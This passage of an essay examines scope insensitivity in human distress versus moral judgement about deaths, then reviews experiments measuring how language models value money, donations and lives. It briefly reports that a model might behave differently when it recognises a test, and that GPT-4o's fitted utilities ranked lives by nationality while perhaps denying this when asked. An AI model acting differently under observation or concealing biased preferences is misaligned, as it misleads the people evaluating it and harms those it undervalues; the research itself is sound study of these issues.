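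Lenman defends *reflective equilibrium*, a method made famous by John Rawls, in which people adjust their principles and their particular judgements until the two agree. Singer thinks this method treats intuitions too much like scientific observations. In his view, a scientific theory has to explain the observations, whereas a moral theory is a guide to action and could require us to reject all our ordinary intuitions. Defenders can widen the method to include evidence about where intuitions come from. Singer accepts this wider version but thinks it allows so much that it hardly counts as a method. Sandberg and Juth (2011) defend reflective equilibrium against him, partly by examining the method he prefers.

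Even a very accommodating method can help the agent, because it specifies what has to withstand scrutiny. For Lenman, considered judgements must do so, not gut reactions, and one way to scrutinise a judgement is to describe the case differently. When the agent starts to think of two floods as one storm, its distress changes but its judgement about the deaths does not. It also has arguments for its judgement and none for the 23% increase in its distress. Its distress is therefore a poor reason to give up the judgement.

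The harder question is how much one life should count against the agent's other interests. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, discusses a similar conflict between three claims that most people accept:

- It is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to avoid getting one's clothes wet.
- It is not seriously wrong to refuse to donate to famine relief.
- How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no difference to our obligation to help them.

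If conspicuousness explains our different reactions to the child and the famine, these claims conflict. Singer rejects the second, while someone who divides would reject the first. Huemer notes that a sceptic could say neither solution is clearly more intuitive, because Singer's reasoning seems to imply that keeping most of one's money is comparable to murder.

Huemer answers that intuitions do not all deserve equal weight. He thinks we should be suspicious of those that favour ourselves or our own society, that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce, or that come from strong emotions. Explaining an intuition in one of these ways can *undercut* it, which means giving us a reason not to rely on it without showing that the opposite is true. For example, discovering that human distress has a ceiling would undercut the 30 units of concern for a million people, but would not show that the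 right figure was 10 million.

By these standards, the claim that we need not donate looks suspicious, because it lets most people who make it keep their money. The reaction to the drowning child is open to some suspicion too, since evolution can easily explain the strong protective feelings that children arouse. But that reaction is not self-serving, and it fits the widely shared belief that a human life matters more than a suit. Huemer argues that evolution is unlikely to have produced the principle that values add up, because our distant ancestors probably did little abstract reasoning. Abstract principles have a different weakness, because people may accept them after thinking only of typical cases.

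Reflection therefore favours multiplying over dividing, though less decisively than it favours the linear judgement. An agent that still believes one stranger's life is worth far more than a holiday, after considering where that belief came from, cannot divide without giving it up. An agent that never held this belief could divide and remain consistent.

### Reasons to leave the mismatch alone

The agent could also keep both its distress and its judgement, and accept the gap between them. Feelings may not have to be consistent with each other, and critics of Dai's argument say that he confuses emotions with decisions. Dai himself is wary of editing emotions. A music lover may regret that a favourite piece no longer moves them, but someone who removed their boredom with one activity and kept the rest might end up doing that activity for ever. Someone who removed their scope insensitivity completely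 might sacrifice everything else they valued for strangers who cared little about them in return. Dai expects that, after careful reflection, people would choose to become more empathetic but stop short of full linearity.

Some philosophers think that parts of the mismatch are not a fault. Slote argues in *Utilitarians are wrong, morality requires treating people unequally* that morality rests on empathy and care, and that we are obliged to give priority to those near us. This would justify caring more about a neighbour than about a distant stranger, but it would not justify caring only 23% more about 2,000 distant strangers than about 1,000 equally distant ones.

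Uncertainty is another reason for restraint. Dai says he is not recommending division, and that the apparent symmetry should make people less sure of their values. The agent cannot deal with this uncertainty just by averaging the two corrections, because the result depends on which value it keeps fixed, and neither view settles that. Suppose it thinks each correction is equally likely to be right. If it keeps the value of the holiday fixed at 5 units and averages the value of a life, a life is worth about 5 units, or one holiday, which is close to the result of multiplying. If it keeps the value of a life fixed and averages the value of the holiday, the holiday is worth half a life on one view and 166,667 lives on the other, or about 83,334 lives on average, which is close to the result of dividing.

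An agent this uncertain has good reason not to change its emotions drastically and irreversibly. It has much less reason to choose between disasters by how much they distress it, because multiplying and dividing both imply that it should save 2,000 strangers before 1,000 others, and that it should prefer a 60% chance of saving 2,000 to the certainty of saving 1,000.

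## Changing feelings or only changing decisions

An agent that uses its judgement to choose between disasters could also try to make its distress proportional to the number of deaths, or it could leave its distress alone and decide by calculation. Trying to change the distress makes more sense if feeling only 23% worse about twice as many deaths is a mistake even when it doesn't affect what the agent does.

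### Emotions of the right size

D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) argue in *The Moralistic Fallacy* that an emotion can fail to fit its object in what they call shape or size. Fear of a harmless moth has the wrong shape, because the moth is not dangerous. Weeks of grief over a lost pen have the wrong size, because the loss is only slightly bad. The agent's distress at 2,000 deaths has the right shape but may be too small.

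The moralistic fallacy is to conclude that an emotion does not fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. A joke can be funny even when it would be cruel to laugh. The agent therefore cannot defend its 23% just by pointing out that more distress would do no good.

The claim that an emotion should be proportionate to its object is stronger than the claim that it is too small. Hurka (2001) defends the stronger claim in *Virtue, Vice, and Value*. He holds that loving good things and hating evil ones are themselves good, and that it is best to divide these attitudes in proportion to how good or evil their objects are. On this view, someone who minds their own pinprick more than a stranger's agony falls far short. The agent also falls short, though less badly, because it should hate 2,000 deaths twice as much as 1,000.

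Hurka's principle concerns ratios, so the agent could follow it without ever feeling more than it does now, but it would then feel almost nothing about a single death. It would do better to follow the principle through its desires and actions, because Hurka counts desiring and pursuing something as ways of loving it, along with taking pleasure in it. An agent that works twice as hard to prevent twice as many deaths is already proportionate in one of these ways, even if its distress is not.

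The philosopher Günther Anders had a more practical reason for wanting larger feelings. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (1956), written after the bombing of Hiroshima, he argued that people can now produce effects far greater than they can imagine or feel. For example, we cannot mourn the hundreds of thousands of people we are able to bomb. Anders thought this was dangerous because feeling normally restrains action, and he called for exercises to stretch the imagination until it matched what we can do.

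Anders did not expect complete success. In 1959 he wrote to Claude Eatherly, who had flown the weather plane over Hiroshima before the bombing and later suffered from guilt. He told Eatherly that nobody's remorse could be adequate to so many deaths. But Anders thought even a failed attempt was useful, because someone who tries and fails to picture the results of an action has a reason to hesitate. This supports trying to imagine large numbers of victims before doing something that could kill them, but it does not require the resulting distress to grow in proportion to the number of victims.

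### What nobody could feel

Nobody can feel a million times as much distress about a million deaths as about one. If people only have duties they can fulfil, nobody has a duty to feel that much. Given D'Arms and Jacobson's distinction, that much distress might still be fitting even though nobody can feel it. But the argument does answer anyone who blames people for not feeling it.

A defender of proportionate feeling could reply that distress varies in duration as well as strength. The agent's total distress at 2,000 deaths would be twice that at 1,000 if it lasted 62% longer. If the agent spent one minute on a single death, it would need about 11 days for a million. This is just about possible for one disaster, but spending a minute on each person who dies in a year would take 114 years.

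One of Dai's critics thinks that scaling emotions is a type error, a programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of thing, such as dividing a word by a number. On this view, multiplication is a method for making decisions when feelings no longer reflect scale, not for feeling a billion times as strongly about a billion birds. The critic adds that multiplication works only for very similar things, such as different numbers of birds. For choices between unlike things, such as overtime and an evening with a novel, the critic trusts what people have learned from experience, because someone who gives up everything they enjoy to earn and donate more may stop developing and achieve less.

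Our feelings about one individual can be distorted too, although the critic thinks they work well at that scale and need no correction. *Thinking, good and bad?* (Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Cryder and others in which people preferred to help attractive victims rather than needy ones. The agent should therefore examine a feeling about one person before multiplying it.

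### An earthquake in China

Adam Smith described an agent of this kind in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). A humane man in Europe hears that an earthquake has swallowed up China and its hundred million inhabitants. He expresses sorrow, reflects on how precarious life is, perhaps considers the effects on trade, and then returns to his business or pleasure. He would lie awake tonight if he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, but he sleeps soundly after the deaths of a hundred million people, provided he has never seen them.

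Smith then asks whether this man would sacrifice all those lives to save his finger, and answers that the thought horrifies us. Since our sympathy for distant strangers is weak, something else must restrain our self-interest. Smith calls it "reason, principle, conscience", and imagines it as an impartial judge within us who reminds us that each of us is only one of the multitude.

The example is good evidence that a decent person does not need proportionate feelings, but it has two limits. First, the man only has to refuse a monstrous bargain, not give anything up to help survivors, and many people who would never kill a stranger to save a finger also never donate to famine relief. Second, a hundred million lives outweigh a finger so obviously that he can judge correctly without any arithmetic. Conscience might be a much worse guide to whether to spend twice as much to prevent 2,000 deaths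 as to prevent 1,000.

Smith attributed the power of conscience to a feeling, the love of what is honourable and of the dignity of our own characters, which he considered stronger than our love of humanity. An agent that decides by calculation also needs a motive to act on the answer, but this motive does not have to grow with the number of victims.

### Telling people about the inconsistency

Researchers have tried several ways to correct people's responses, the simplest of which is to point out the inconsistency. When Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave donors a lesson about it, gifts to one little girl fell by about half and gifts to the many stayed almost unchanged. The lesson also weakened the link between feeling and giving. Among people who read about the girl, the correlation between feelings and donations was 0.55 without the lesson and 0.34 when the lesson came first.

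Two further experiments produced the same pattern without a lesson. In one, 159 people read about the girl, about millions of hungry Africans, or about both before deciding how much to give. They gave $2.38 after reading only about the girl, $1.43 after reading about both, and $1.14 after reading only the statistics. In the other, 165 people first solved arithmetic problems or answered questions about their feelings, such as what they felt on hearing the word "baby". People gave the girl $1.19 after arithmetic and $2.34 after the questions about feelings, but the task made no reliable difference to what they gave in response to statistics.

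Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues looked for a more effective kind of reflection. They asked 245 students in Israel how much of a possible 100-shekel prize they would give towards cancer treatment for one child or for eight. Some decided straight away. Others were first told to rely only on rational considerations, or first rated how much weight empathy, identification, the number of children and the scope of the problem should have.

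| Correction | Gift to one child, without and with correction | Gift to many, without and with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson about the inconsistency (Small and colleagues) | $2.83 and $1.36 | $1.17 and $1.26 |
| Arithmetic instead of questions about feelings (Small and colleagues) | $2.34 and $1.19 | $1.45 and $1.54 |
| Reflection before deciding, Israel (Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues) | 65 and 47 shekels | 39 and 52 shekels |

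Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues concluded that reflection reduces giving overall, because the fall in gifts to one child was statistically significant and the rise in gifts to eight was not. Averaged over the two appeals, however, gifts fell only from about 52 shekels to 49, so most of the money the single child lost may have gone to the group. But a parallel study of 655 people in Sweden also found that reflection removed the single child's advantage without creating one for the eight.

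These experiments were not a fair test of calculation. Participants were told to be rational or to consider the number of children, but nobody had to decide what one child's treatment was worth and multiply by eight. The donors also had at most $5 or 100 shekels to give.

A more basic problem is that Maier and others, in a replication listed by FORRT, failed to reproduce Small and colleagues' findings. They estimated that whether people saw an identified victim or statistics explained none of the variation in the results, with an upper bound of about 0.3%. The original experiments are therefore a warning about what can happen when people reflect, but not a reliable forecast.

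Small and colleagues themselves suspected that reflection could increase generosity when sympathy is weak for a bad reason, such as the victims' nationality. They cite a study in which people judged who deserved subsidised AIDS treatment. When distracted by a second task, politically liberal participants gave less help to patients they blamed for their illness, but they helped all patients equally when they could think without distraction.

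### Asking about one person first

Unit asking is closer to real multiplication. A fundraiser first asks how much someone would hypothetically give to help one person, and then how much they will actually give to help the whole group. Simmons (2013) recounts in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations* that the method's inventors, Hsee and others, started from the observation that people asked to help one needy child offer almost the same amount as other people asked to help 20.

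The first results showed large increases in donations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*, 320 employees of a Chinese company were asked to help 40 students in rural Sichuan, and those who first considered one student gave about 90% more than those who did not. The increase was more than 500% in an appeal to 101 wealthy business students on behalf of 70 doctoral students. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in *Unit Asking*, found that the method also raised donations for animals and the environment.

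However, a donor who doubles every donation becomes more generous but no more sensitive to scope. Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, separated these two effects by asking 1,979 Americans how much they would give towards Christmas presents for either 20 or 200 poor children. Without unit asking, the average offer was $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200. With it, the averages were $63 and $204. The scope elasticity, which would be 1 for a linear valuation, therefore rose from 0.28 to 0.51. The donations were hypothetical, though, and a few enormous offers strongly influenced the $204 average.

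*Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) reports a less encouraging result. Across four studies with 2,045 people, the method gave donations a one-off boost, but larger groups did not attract more. Asking about steadily larger groups before reaching the total usually raised donations further, but still did not make them depend on the total. In a fifth study, which asked people to value a benefit instead of donating, answers responded to scope whichever way the researchers asked.

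The wording also matters. In *The potential and pitfalls of unit asking in reducing scope insensitivity*, Moche, Erlandsson and colleagues (2023) asked 3,442 people to act as policymakers and rate medical projects in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In the first two studies, people who had just rated a project for one patient in another village were often less keen to help the group. They may have felt they had already done their part. In the third study, people who first considered one of the 20 children in the project itself rated the project 87 out of 100, compared with 82 for people who considered only the group and 80 for people who began with a child elsewhere. But the method did not reliably change how much people would spend.

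The most useful evidence on whether to change feelings or only decisions comes from an experiment by Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll about 20 children with cancer. Unit asking, in which people consider one child before the group, raised the average offer from $42 to $79 but had no reliable effect on any of seven measures of feeling. Asking people to rate their feelings before deciding what to give increased offers from those who considered only the group, but not from those who had first considered one child. A letter from the parents of a girl who had died of cancer distressed people more than general information about the hospital did, yet they offered less ($56 rather than $71). So people's decisions can change without their feelings changing, and stronger feelings do not always lead to larger gifts.

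### Feelings that people hold back

The agent might find it easier to change its distress if that distress is weak because the agent habitually suppresses it. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) argue that people expect the suffering of a large group to overwhelm them or cost them money, so they stop themselves from feeling distress about it. In a preliminary study, 61 students rated helping eight children in Darfur as more expensive than helping one (4.5 against 3.3 on a seven-point scale).

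Their later experiments looked at how people manage emotion. Only people who were good at controlling their feelings felt less compassion for eight children than for one. The same drop appeared when the researchers told people to damp down their emotions, but not when people were told to let themselves feel. Second-by-second ratings suggested that people prevented compassion for the group from arising, rather than feeling a surge of it and then suppressing it.

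The replication in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* makes this explanation doubtful, at least where money is the motive, because expecting to be asked for a donation made practically no difference. But it did not repeat the two experiments on managing emotion, so people could still suppress their emotions for other reasons.

Even if Cameron and Payne are right, letting the feeling come would only stop compassion from falling as the number of victims grows. It would not make compassion for eight children eight times as strong as compassion for one. The agent could reasonably try it, for instance by reading about several victims without looking away, but it should not expect its feelings to become proportional, or wait for them to change before changing its decisions.

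### Four steps for a decision

Suppose the agent advises a relief fund that is considering two flood-warning systems, each costing $300,000. The first would certainly prevent 40 deaths. The second has a 50% chance of preventing 400 deaths and otherwise does nothing. The two are almost equally good on the agent's distress curve, but the agent can reach a better answer in four steps.

1. **Compare the options side by side.** The agent lists the number of deaths each system would prevent, the chance of success and the cost, and leaves out the size of the surrounding population. On average the first system prevents 40 deaths and the second prevents 200.
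2. **Fix the value of one unit.** The agent decides what it would pay to prevent one death, thinking of someone whom these systems would protect, and writes the figure down before working out any totals. Suppose it settles on $5,000. This is where it has to choose between multiplying and dividing, because the figure also determines how lives compare with everything else it could buy.
3. **Multiply.** The first system is worth $200,000, less than its cost, and the second is worth $1 million. The agent should not reduce the second figure because it feels too large. If a total is more than the fund can afford, that is a fact about the budget and not about the victims, and the fund should buy whatever prevents the most deaths for its money.
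4. **Check the result by splitting.** If the 400 people live in eight towns of 50, the agent values the system town by town. Each town comes to $125,000 and all eight to $1 million. A different total would mean that the agent's feelings had crept back in or that it had made an arithmetical mistake.

The first step has a drawback that the agent should watch for. Small and colleagues report that when Kogut and Ritov let people give to one child, to a group, or to both, the amounts became similar, but fewer people gave and the average gift was smaller than when each appeal appeared alone. The agent can partly guard against this by fixing the value of one life before comparing totals, so that a long list of victims doesn't lower that value unnoticed.

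The fourth step can detect a curved valuation but not a bad unit value, so $5 per death would pass as easily as $5 million. The agent has to test the unit value in other ways, such as asking whether it would accept the same figure for a neighbour, or for someone less appealing than the person it first imagined.

The procedure is for decisions about similar harms to different people. The agent cannot use it to decide how many headaches outweigh a death or how much of its life to devote to strangers. None of the experiments above tested all four steps together, but the steps do not require the agent to feel more than it does now.

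### Signs that the correction has gone wrong

Small and colleagues wrote that insight into the inconsistency "seems to breed callousness". One participant in the debate about Dai's argument admitted that the only way to cope with so much need was not to care. The agent can watch for callousness by comparing how much it gives in total before and after it starts to calculate. If it gives less to individuals and no more to anyone else, it has lowered its concern for individuals without deciding to.

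Cameron and Payne cite evidence that professional caregivers report more compassion fatigue, a loss of sensitivity to the people in their care, when they are responsible for more people. An agent that tried to feel every death would put itself in a similar position. Warning signs of exhaustion include avoiding the news, or feeling like a killer after paying for a haircut because the money could have saved someone. One donor's remedy is to decide about once a year how much to give, then live on the rest without reconsidering at every purchase.

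Comparing disasters by size can weaken concern for individuals, because there is nearly always a larger disaster to compare with the present one. Small and colleagues observe that the deaths of 11 September 2001 can seem almost inconsequential beside the slaughter in Rwanda, which was itself far smaller than the toll of AIDS in Africa. Someone who keeps making such comparisons may end up treating the death a friend is mourning as just one of the year's 60 million. The linear judgement does not support this, because on that judgement every death counts in full.

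## Measuring valuations and judgements in language models

A machine's distress could also lag behind its judgement. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, can rate how an outcome would feel, choose between outcomes and state moral judgements, so researchers can look for this mismatch in them. The results are harder to interpret than those from people, because a language model may feel nothing.

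### What ratings, choices and statements can show

When a model rates how bad an outcome would feel, the rating shows how the model describes that outcome in emotional terms. Models learn from text full of people describing their feelings, so the rating is not evidence of an emotion. Something inside the model may still correspond to it. Raiyan (2026), in *Narrative over Numbers*, cites research by the AI company Anthropic that found internal representations of fear and distress which affect what a model does. But these representations need not involve any experience, so "felt valuation" in a model can only mean *reported* feeling.

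Choices are easier to interpret, because a system can give weight to deaths in its choices without feeling anything. But most experiments only ask a model which option it would choose, so the model gives nothing up. Alexander and Kling (2026) note in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that economists can compare what people say they would pay with what they do pay, whereas a model never pays. The nearest equivalent is to compare a model's answers with its behaviour when it carries out a task, though it might behave differently if it recognises a test.

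When a language model outputs that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000, this shows that it can produce a widely accepted answer. The same statement from a person would be a value judgement if it were sincere, but it is unclear what sincerity means for a system whose training rewards answers that people like. Researchers can at least check whether the model gives the same answer when they reword the question, and whether it uses that answer in other tasks.

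### Money, rated alone and together

Marks and Vollberg asked nine models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They also had earlier results from a tenth model, which had learned only to continue text. For gains and losses separately, they fitted the curve

$$v(x)=\beta x^{\rho},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the rating for £1 and $\rho$ is the exponent.

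When the nine models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents ranged from 0.01 to 0.37. The largest sum was 60 times the smallest, so its rating would be 4.5 times as strong as the smallest sum's with an exponent of 0.37, but only 4% stronger with an exponent of 0.01. The tenth model also had a very low exponent, about 0.07, so the pattern may come from the text that models learn from rather than from later training.

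The limited scale explains part of this. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of up to £2 at about +38 on average, which left little room to rate larger gains higher. But it also compressed its ratings of losses, where it had plenty of room. It rated losses of up to £2 at about −10 on average, and losses of £6 to £12 at about −26. The larger losses were nearly nine times the smaller ones on average, but their ratings were less than three times as strong.

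Eight of the nine models rated gains more strongly than equal losses, while people doing the same task had rated them about equally. A model's ratings of lives saved could therefore follow a different curve from its ratings of deaths.

Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums together in one prompt. Their exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, which is close to linear. When these models rated the sums one at a time but could see their earlier ratings, the exponents rose less, to between 0.34 and 0.56. Answering with a list might by itself encourage a model to spread its ratings out, but that can't explain this smaller rise, because the models gave only one rating per prompt. A second study, about changes in stock prices, found the same progression.

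The models also chose between certain sums and gambles with even odds. Five of the nine, including Kimi K2.5, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it was worth more on average, and at most 10% of the time when it was worth less. Kimi K2.5's separate ratings of gains grew as the amount raised to the power 0.20. If it had chosen by those ratings, it would have preferred a certain £1 to an even chance of £12, because half of $12^{0.2}$ is 0.82, which is less than $1^{0.2} = 1$. The other four models followed expected value less closely, and one of them, GPT-4o mini, took the gamble more than half the time even when it was worth less on average.

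Marks and Vollberg then tried to predict the two models' choices from the models' own ratings. These predictions were generally no better than predictions from the sums of money. The one exception was Kimi K2.5 when it could see its earlier ratings, and even then predictions from the sums of money did as well once the researchers fitted them to each run separately.

Marks and Vollberg warn against concluding that these models feel one way and choose another. Choosing always involves comparing outcomes, while rating them separately does not, and the ratings were also close to linear when the models saw all the sums together. Part of the gap between ratings and choices therefore comes from the difference between separate and joint evaluation, as it may for the hypothetical agent. The outcomes were also small sums of money rather than deaths, and a model that has learned to calculate expected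 winnings might not treat lives in the same way.

### People in need and lives at stake

Raiyan's experiments are closer to the human studies of sick children. In one, 16 models each had a hypothetical $5 to donate to people in need. As the number of people rose from one to three million, the average donation fell from $3.29 to $2.38, an elasticity of about −0.02. But the models differed a lot. Donations from Llama 3 70B fell steeply, while those from Granite 3.3 and Qwen3-235B did not depend on the number.

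This does not prove that the models valued three million people less than one. A gift of $5 may help no more people in a large crisis than in a small one, so even an agent with a linear valuation would have no clear reason to give more. It might give less if it thought the money would make no visible difference. The $5 limit is also a problem, because some models gave the whole amount in nearly every case. In another experiment, models read a full description of either one victim or eight and gave almost the same amount, $3.60 and $3.59.

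Without instructions on how to reason, models gave 17 cents more to one identified child than to victims described by statistics. The difference grew to 42 cents when Raiyan told them to think step by step about the situation and the effect of a donation, and disappeared when they had to reason about lives saved per dollar. A lesson about the bias widened the gap, because the models then gave the child as much as before and the statistical victims less, even though they could almost always describe the bias when asked.

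Models that reported more distress also tended to donate more. However, they gave their distress ratings after their donation amounts, so they may have matched the ratings to the donations.

*Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varies the number of lives more directly. Models had to decide whether to sacrifice some people to save others, with the ratio of lives saved to lives sacrificed ranging from 1:10 to 10:1. When the dilemma was presented as text, most models chose the sacrifice more often as the ratio improved, with Llama 3.2 90B going from about 10% of cases to about 60%. When the same dilemma was presented as an image, the ratio often had much less effect on the models' choices.

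The text results show that these models respond to numbers, but they cannot show whether the valuation is linear, because an agent minimising deaths and an agent minimising $N^{0.3}$ would both start to act when the number saved exceeded the number sacrificed.

### Fitting utilities to choices between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the amounts behind such choices. They asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options in the opposite order.

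To turn the answers into numbers, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next around a mean $\mu$, with variance $\sigma^2$. If $F(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, the model's chance of choosing x over y is

$$F\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

If the means are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best matched the choices. One set of utilities fitted the choices of larger models well. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples of preferences were circular.

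For lives in each country X, they then fitted the curve

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X.$$

To find an exchange rate, Mazeika and colleagues calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as a given number in another. If both curves have the same slope $a$, the ratio is $e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$ at every scale. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They add that the same model might deny such preferences if asked directly. That would be a mismatch between its choices and its stated judgements, although it concerns whose lives count rather than how many.

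The logarithm matters for scope because an agent that chose gambles by this curve would be indifferent between saving 1,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving 100 or 10,000, although the gamble would save 5,050 on average.

But the curve may be less worrying than it seems, because it could describe how easily the model tells numbers apart rather than how much it values each life. When a model chooses between outcomes that are certain, the fitted utilities depend on how consistently it picks one over another. If the variances are similar, a logarithmic curve means that the model picks 2,000 lives over 1,000 as consistently as it picks two over one. Fechner derived his logarithmic law of sensation from a similar fact about which differences people notice. In the larger models, however, the utility of a gamble came closer to the average utility of its outcomes, which is some evidence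 that the fitted numbers represent real amounts. Gambles on numbers of lives would be a more direct test.

Critics have focused on the wording of the question. A model might read it as asking which piece of news it would rather hear, and news that someone has survived an illness is not surprising. When one critic reran the experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, spelling out that the people in the other option would die, the preferences between nationalities and religions became much weaker. The order of the options may also matter. In the critic's test, GPT-4o mini preferred receiving $30 to saving a stranger in 68% of cases with one order, and almost always chose to save the stranger with the other. (One of the paper's authors tried the first version and found that the model always chose to save the stranger.) When other researchers let GPT-4o choose a neutral answer, it consistently valued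 lives equally.

One author replied that the utilities were stable under several other changes of wording, but agreed that no single utility function covers every prompt. In the team's later tests, letting the models reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to equality. The author also argued that hypothetical preferences are still worth studying, since most people would worry about someone who said they hated people from a certain country, even without evidence that this person would harm those people.

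Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's fitted utilities affect the quality of its work. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant proposal summaries and technical incident reports, and translated texts. The researchers told the models that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a certain nationality. Other models judged the work without knowing the prize.

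Work for a highly ranked outcome beat work for a low-ranked one only 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. The models' effort did vary in other conditions. Their work was better 76.8% of the time when the instructions stressed the importance of doing well, and work for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with work for no stated cause. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in more than 60% of open-ended questions. Fitted utilities therefore seem to be better at predicting what a model will say it would choose than how hard it will work for an outcome.

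### Advice about what to pay

Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey about cleaner rivers and lakes and asked how a household should vote at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. Asking for advice avoided the question of the models' own preferences. If a model advises a household to pay less for a policy that delivers more, it has made a mistake regardless of any preferences it has.

The newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every scope test that the researchers could score, but their valuations were far from proportional to the area improved. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5's votes implied a value of $1,155 a year for an improvement in the local river basin, and $1,463 for the same improvement across a region about 25 times larger that included the basin. GPT-5.6 Terra's figures were $1,623 and $2,066. Both pairs give an elasticity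 of 0.07. People in the original survey valued the two improvements at $316 and $300. A household can reasonably care most about the water near its home, so an elasticity of 1 is not the right standard here. Two older models made a clearer mistake by valuing the region less than the basin inside it in five of eight comparisons.

The form of the question made a large difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted every time to pay $3,000 a year. Alexander and Kling had earlier asked it to name the highest acceptable tax for a household with a higher income, and its median answers were only between $575 and $1,650. Its answers were 2.8 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure.

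The length of a description can affect a model's valuation more than the size of the benefit does. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), a longer description of a harbour view nearly doubled the amount that Gemini 3.1 Pro's choices implied it would pay, and more than quadrupled the amount for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Making the area of cleaner water 25 times larger raised the amount for Claude Sonnet 5 by only 27%.

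### Stated values and mixed-up values

A model's stated values can also differ from the values it favours in its choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten broad values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The models then chose between responses to 3,000 real requests for advice posted on Reddit, with each response representing a different value. The correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who did both tasks.

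These correlations are based on only ten values, and picking a response from a list is not the same as acting. But the results suggest that a model's self-description is a poor guide to its choices. Self-description is also a less stable measure, since rewording the questionnaire changed the models' scores by about 9% on average, compared with 2.5% for the requests for advice. None of the ten values concerns how badness increases with the number of deaths, so a model could state a linear judgement more consistently than it describes its general values.

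A rating may also measure something other than what the question asks about. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked models to rate sentences for morality and grammar. On a grammar scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5 7B gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about paying for clean water. Similarly, when the model rated the monetary value of objects mentioned in descriptions of good and bad deeds, its ratings correlated more strongly with how moral the deed was (0.73) than with the object's actual price (no more than 0.30).

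Grammar and price hardly affected the models' moral ratings, so the confusion ran in one direction. To test the cause, Cho and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguishes good deeds from bad ones and reversed it while the model was rating prices. The ratings' correlation with real prices then rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The effect varied between models, and the largest commercial ones did not show it in their answers.

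Cho and colleagues did not vary the number of victims, but their findings suggest a risk for experiments that do. When researchers ask a model how much it would pay to prevent a disaster, its answer may partly reflect how morally shocking the description is. A vivid account of ten deaths could get a higher figure than a dry account of a thousand, even if the model's moral ratings rank the thousand deaths as worse.

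### Whether a given model is scope insensitive

A single model can look almost completely insensitive to scope or almost perfectly linear. The table gives exponents or elasticities for several of the experiments above, with 1 meaning linear and 0 meaning flat.

| Model | What it did | Exponent or elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Rated monetary gains one at a time | 0.20 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Rated gains one at a time with its earlier ratings in view | 0.56 |
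| Kimi K2.5 | Rated all gains together | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Advised on a tax for cleaner water | 0.07 |
| Average of 16 models | Donated to between one and three million people | −0.02 |

The first three rows are the most informative, because the model and the sums of money stay the same and only the presentation changes. They show that Kimi K2.5 has no single exponent to compare with its judgement. The last two rows involve different goods and questions, so they do not show that those models are less sensitive than Kimi K2.5.

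Researchers could test whether a model resembles the hypothetical agent by using the same death tolls in three measures. They could ask the model to rate distress at each toll on a scale with no upper limit, first separately and then together. They could ask directly how many times as bad the larger disaster is. They could also offer a choice between 1,000 certain deaths and a chance of 2,000, and find the chance at which the model is indifferent. The agent would be indifferent at 50% if it chose by its judgement and at 81% if it chose by its distress.

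Each question would need several wordings, and some of the choices should be part of a task, such as allocating a relief budget. If the model kept answering "twice as bad" while its point of indifference stayed near 81%, it would have the agent's mismatch between judgement and choice. If the point of indifference moved between 50% and 81% as the wording changed, the model would have no stable valuation for its judgement to conflict with.

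## Revising the values of an artificial agent

An AI system that divides a disaster relief budget might answer, when its designers ask, that 2,000 deaths are twice as bad as 1,000, while its distress ratings and allocations both follow the hypothetical agent's 0.3 curve. This example is simplified, since tests of real models have found less stable patterns. The designers can retrain the system's ratings, choices or statements, and a more advanced system might be able to change them itself.

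### Which state holds the system's values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose program has a slot containing the instruction to maximise paperclips. Anyone could learn Clippy's values by reading the slot, and its behaviour would only be evidence of them. Carlsmith points out that people have no such slot, only a tangle of beliefs, habits and wishes. Language models don't have one either. Training adjusts billions of numbers, none of which is labelled as the value of a life. So designers have to decide what to count as a model's values, and whether retraining revises those values depends on their decision.

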